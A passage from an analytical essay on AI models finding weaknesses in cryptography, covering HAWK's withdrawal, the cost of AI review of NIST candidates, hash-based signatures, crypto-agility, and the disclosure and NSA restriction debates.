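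The defenders are mostly right about HAWK. The third round had almost two years left, and other groups were about to publish attacks that would probably have defeated HAWK-512 anyway. But the contest may have encouraged the weakness, because NIST wanted a large performance advantage over its existing lattice signatures, which gave the designers a reason to keep keys small.

One success is also weak evidence about flaws that nobody finds in time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) write that the weaknesses they disclosed in December lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The affected algorithms had therefore passed every earlier review despite having those weaknesses.

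### Searching candidates with AI

Anthropic expects AI review of specifications to become a powerful tool for developing standards. NIST could, for example, have a model attack every candidate before each round. Each of Anthropic's two searches cost roughly $100,000. At that rate, covering the 40 first-round candidates would have cost about $4 million, the 14 in the second round $1.4 million and the nine in the third $900,000. That is cheap compared with replacing a standard after millions of devices have adopted it.

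The actual cost would probably be higher. Both of Anthropic's searches ended when they succeeded, but a search that finds nothing continues until someone decides to stop it. People also have to check the results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to check the AES attack, and at that rate 40 similar claims would occupy them for more than three years. Requiring a working program or a machine-checked proof would shorten the checking considerably.

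If the teams paid for their own reviews, small academic groups would be at a disadvantage and every team would have a reason to stop early. If AI companies donated the reviews, they would choose which schemes got the most attention. NIST could avoid both problems by paying for the reviews itself and giving each candidate the same budget.

Vetting algorithms with AI would still require access to suitable models. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. HAWK was never widely used, but the candidate signature scheme FAEST relies on AES, which is. A serious review of FAEST would therefore include asking a model to attack AES, which is the kind of request the safeguards are meant to stop.

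It is also hard to say how much confidence to draw from a search that finds no practical attack. Valsorda thought Anthropic's impractical November attack on lattices should, if anything, increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because the laboratories were examining them and this was the best attack they had found. But the same work left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

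Finding no flaw in an algorithm is stronger evidence that it is secure when the search would probably have found one that existed. Suppose one candidate algorithm in five has a serious flaw. If a search finds such flaws 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%.

Nobody knows how often models find new mathematical flaws. Scores on *CryptanalysisBench* may overstate the rate, because a model can reproduce published attacks from its training data. An empty result can also be badly misleading. The first runs of the AES search found nothing, but the model had barely attempted the problem.

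A useful report of a search that found nothing would therefore give the model, the budget and the instructions, and show how the same setup performed on schemes with flaws that the model couldn't have read about. It would also need an expiry date, because newer models do much better on *CryptanalysisBench* than those from a year earlier.

### Messy ciphers and neat mathematics

Matthew Green argued after the July announcement that AI threatens public-key cryptography more than symmetric ciphers. He compared designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. The designer can combine many fast, untidy operations because anyone with the key can undo them one at a time.

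A public-key scheme needs something much rarer: a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a hidden shortcut, called a trapdoor, that only the owner of the secret key has. Cryptographers know only a handful of convenient mathematical problems that allow this, including those behind RSA, elliptic curves and lattices. Green thinks too few people have studied even RSA to rule out better attacks. But he considers the timing fortunate because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms.

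The two July attacks fit this argument. By the heuristic estimates, the versions of HAWK meant for use lost nearly half their bits of security, while full AES lost none.

Green's distinction is a matter of degree, though. The Möbius Bridge works because the AES S-box has a simple formula, and Mythos Preview also broke 13-round LEA, another symmetric cipher, in practice. The stronger part of the argument may be that symmetric ciphers are easy to repair. Increasing AES from ten rounds to 14 would take about 40% more computation and leave the encrypted data the same size, while moving to HAWK's larger version would more than double the size of its keys and signatures.

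This is also an argument for hash-based signatures, which need no trapdoor. In the simplest kind, the signer prepares two random secrets for each bit of a 256-bit message digest and publishes the hash of every secret. To sign, they reveal one secret from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A verifier hashes the revealed secrets and checks that the results match the published hashes. A forger would have to work backwards from a hash to the secret.

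Such a key can safely sign only one message. NIST's standard SLH-DSA overcomes this limit by arranging an enormous number of small keys in trees and publishing a short value from the top. Its security depends on the hash function, which is messy in the way Green describes. Hash functions can fail too, but finding two files with the same digest, the kind of failure that ended trust in SHA-1, wouldn't be enough to forge an SLH-DSA signature.

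The drawback is size. When a browser opens a secure page, it typically receives one signature on its own and two certificates, each containing a public key and a signature. The table gives the sizes in bytes, using SLH-DSA's smallest signatures.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Two keys and three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 | 64 | 320 |
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 3,713 |
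| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 3,792 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,884 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 23,632 |

Signing with this version of SLH-DSA also takes about two million hash computations. That is easily manageable for a manufacturer that signs one firmware update a month, but too much computation for a busy web server. Two strangers who want to agree on an encryption key still need a scheme with more mathematical structure than hash functions provide, such as ML-KEM.

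### Ciphers that few people have studied

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* calls HAWK and AES "the wrong things to worry about" and expresses more concern about proprietary ciphers in industrial and defence products, national algorithms and the lightweight cryptography in cheap devices. Some of these have survived only because no capable person found them worth attacking. At about $100,000 and a week per result, many more become worth attacking. Anthropic makes a similar point about the "long tail" of ciphers and says it has begun auditing other schemes.

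However, the price comes from attacks on published designs. Mythos Preview could read decades of research on AES, and its HAWK attack combined published results. A secret cipher has no such literature, and an attacker may first have to extract the design from a chip. But a design that no specialist has examined may contain mistakes that take hours to find instead of a week.

The main example, LEA, is a weak one because it is an international standard that cryptanalysts had already studied. The flaw in SpoC is better evidence because models found it in a full-strength cipher that human reviewers had apparently not examined closely.

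The author advises companies to list their non-standard cryptography first, and to ask suppliers which algorithms a product uses and how they would update it. This advice still seems sound. One reason given for preferring standard algorithms is that people who find flaws in them will publish. That reason is now weaker, because in December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they withheld the details.

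### What it takes to change one signature algorithm

NIST describes crypto-agility as the ability to replace algorithms across software, hardware and protocols while keeping systems secure and running. HAWK's withdrawal didn't test this ability, because no one had to replace the scheme. If NIST had standardized HAWK before anyone found the attack, every user would have had to replace it while keeping their systems secure and running.

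A company that wants to move its signatures from ECDSA to ML-DSA first has to find out where it uses ECDSA. In its December advisory, as quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), the NSA tells operators to record the algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. Much of this cryptography is in products from other suppliers, so the company may have to ask them.

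Next, the company has to update its software libraries and every program that assumes a particular signature size. A database field sized for a 64-byte ECDSA signature can't hold a 2,420-byte ML-DSA-44 signature. The company then needs new certificates, and it has to configure the computers that check them to trust the new issuing key before servers start using the certificates. During the changeover, many servers have to support both algorithms.

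The new signatures add little protection until the verifying computers stop accepting the old ones, because an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures will present a forged ECDSA certificate. Companies therefore have to switch the old algorithm off, and they usually discover the systems they overlooked when they do.

Some devices have the verification code fixed in hardware, so the company has to replace them, isolate them from the network or accept the risk. Updatable devices use ECDSA to verify the update that installs ML-DSA, so they need to receive it while ECDSA signatures are still trustworthy.

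Most organizations would need years to change an algorithm, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the December weaknesses first-hand, expect to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

An executive order earlier in 2026 also brought the US federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, Otto reports. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that in October NIST decided to discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves at all key sizes after 2030. By December 3, NIST (2026) had called for a re-evaluation and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

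Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He compares it to preparing for the Y2K bug without the years of planning and testing.

Agility can also create weaknesses. Software that supports several algorithms contains more code, and an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using the weakest option they both support. In 2015, researchers did this to web connections, forcing them to use weak keys left over from US export rules of the 1990s.

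*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* recommends giving cryptographic agility its own budget and building it during the post-quantum migration, when companies have to work on all the affected systems anyway. That seems better than paying to search for those systems twice. Hurst adds that systems should be able to change algorithms again without an outage. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on structured lattices, so a future advance against that structure could force a second migration.

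### When the weak algorithm is already in use

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a vulnerability that immediately affected real systems. It said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry, and planned to discuss the role of language models at an academic workshop within weeks. No outcome of that workshop seems to have been published by early December. Glenn Gerstell, the former NSA general counsel, wondered in July whether strong encryption would still be safe in two years. A little over four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

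The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods and exact discovery dates secret.

The HAWK disclosure is a poor model for handling an attack on a widely used algorithm. Anthropic shared the HAWK attack with ten designers, who checked it and withdrew the scheme, but no single team can withdraw an algorithm used across the internet. The usual deadlines in software security, often about 90 days before the finder publishes, are also too short, since replacing an algorithm can take years.

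Secrecy does help, because naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look. In the AES search, the model stopped trying until a researcher insisted that a better attack was worth looking for. Anyone who knows a weakness exists has a much stronger reason to keep searching.

Soghoian says outsiders have to rely on hints, because the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and NIST has named no algorithms. A company that uses both RSA and elliptic curves therefore can't tell which to replace first. Publishing the affected algorithms and key sizes but not the method might be a better compromise, especially as the NSA's advisory has already led outsiders to suspect particular curves.

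Soghoian also says that the US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he considers it biased toward secrecy and doubts that it covers mathematical attacks. That leaves the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government systems, with much influence over what the public learns.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography research, a first look at significant findings and limits on what commercial users can do. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions.

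The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) had argued a week earlier that cryptography improves through inconvenient discoveries, whether people or machines make them, and that nobody can declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The July results support her view, since researchers in China and Singapore independently found an attack closely related to the Möbius Bridge, and US clearance rules might not have applied to them.

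Broad restrictions would also conflict with using AI to review candidate algorithms. Many of the people who attack NIST's candidates are academics outside the United States, who would have little chance of getting an American security clearance.
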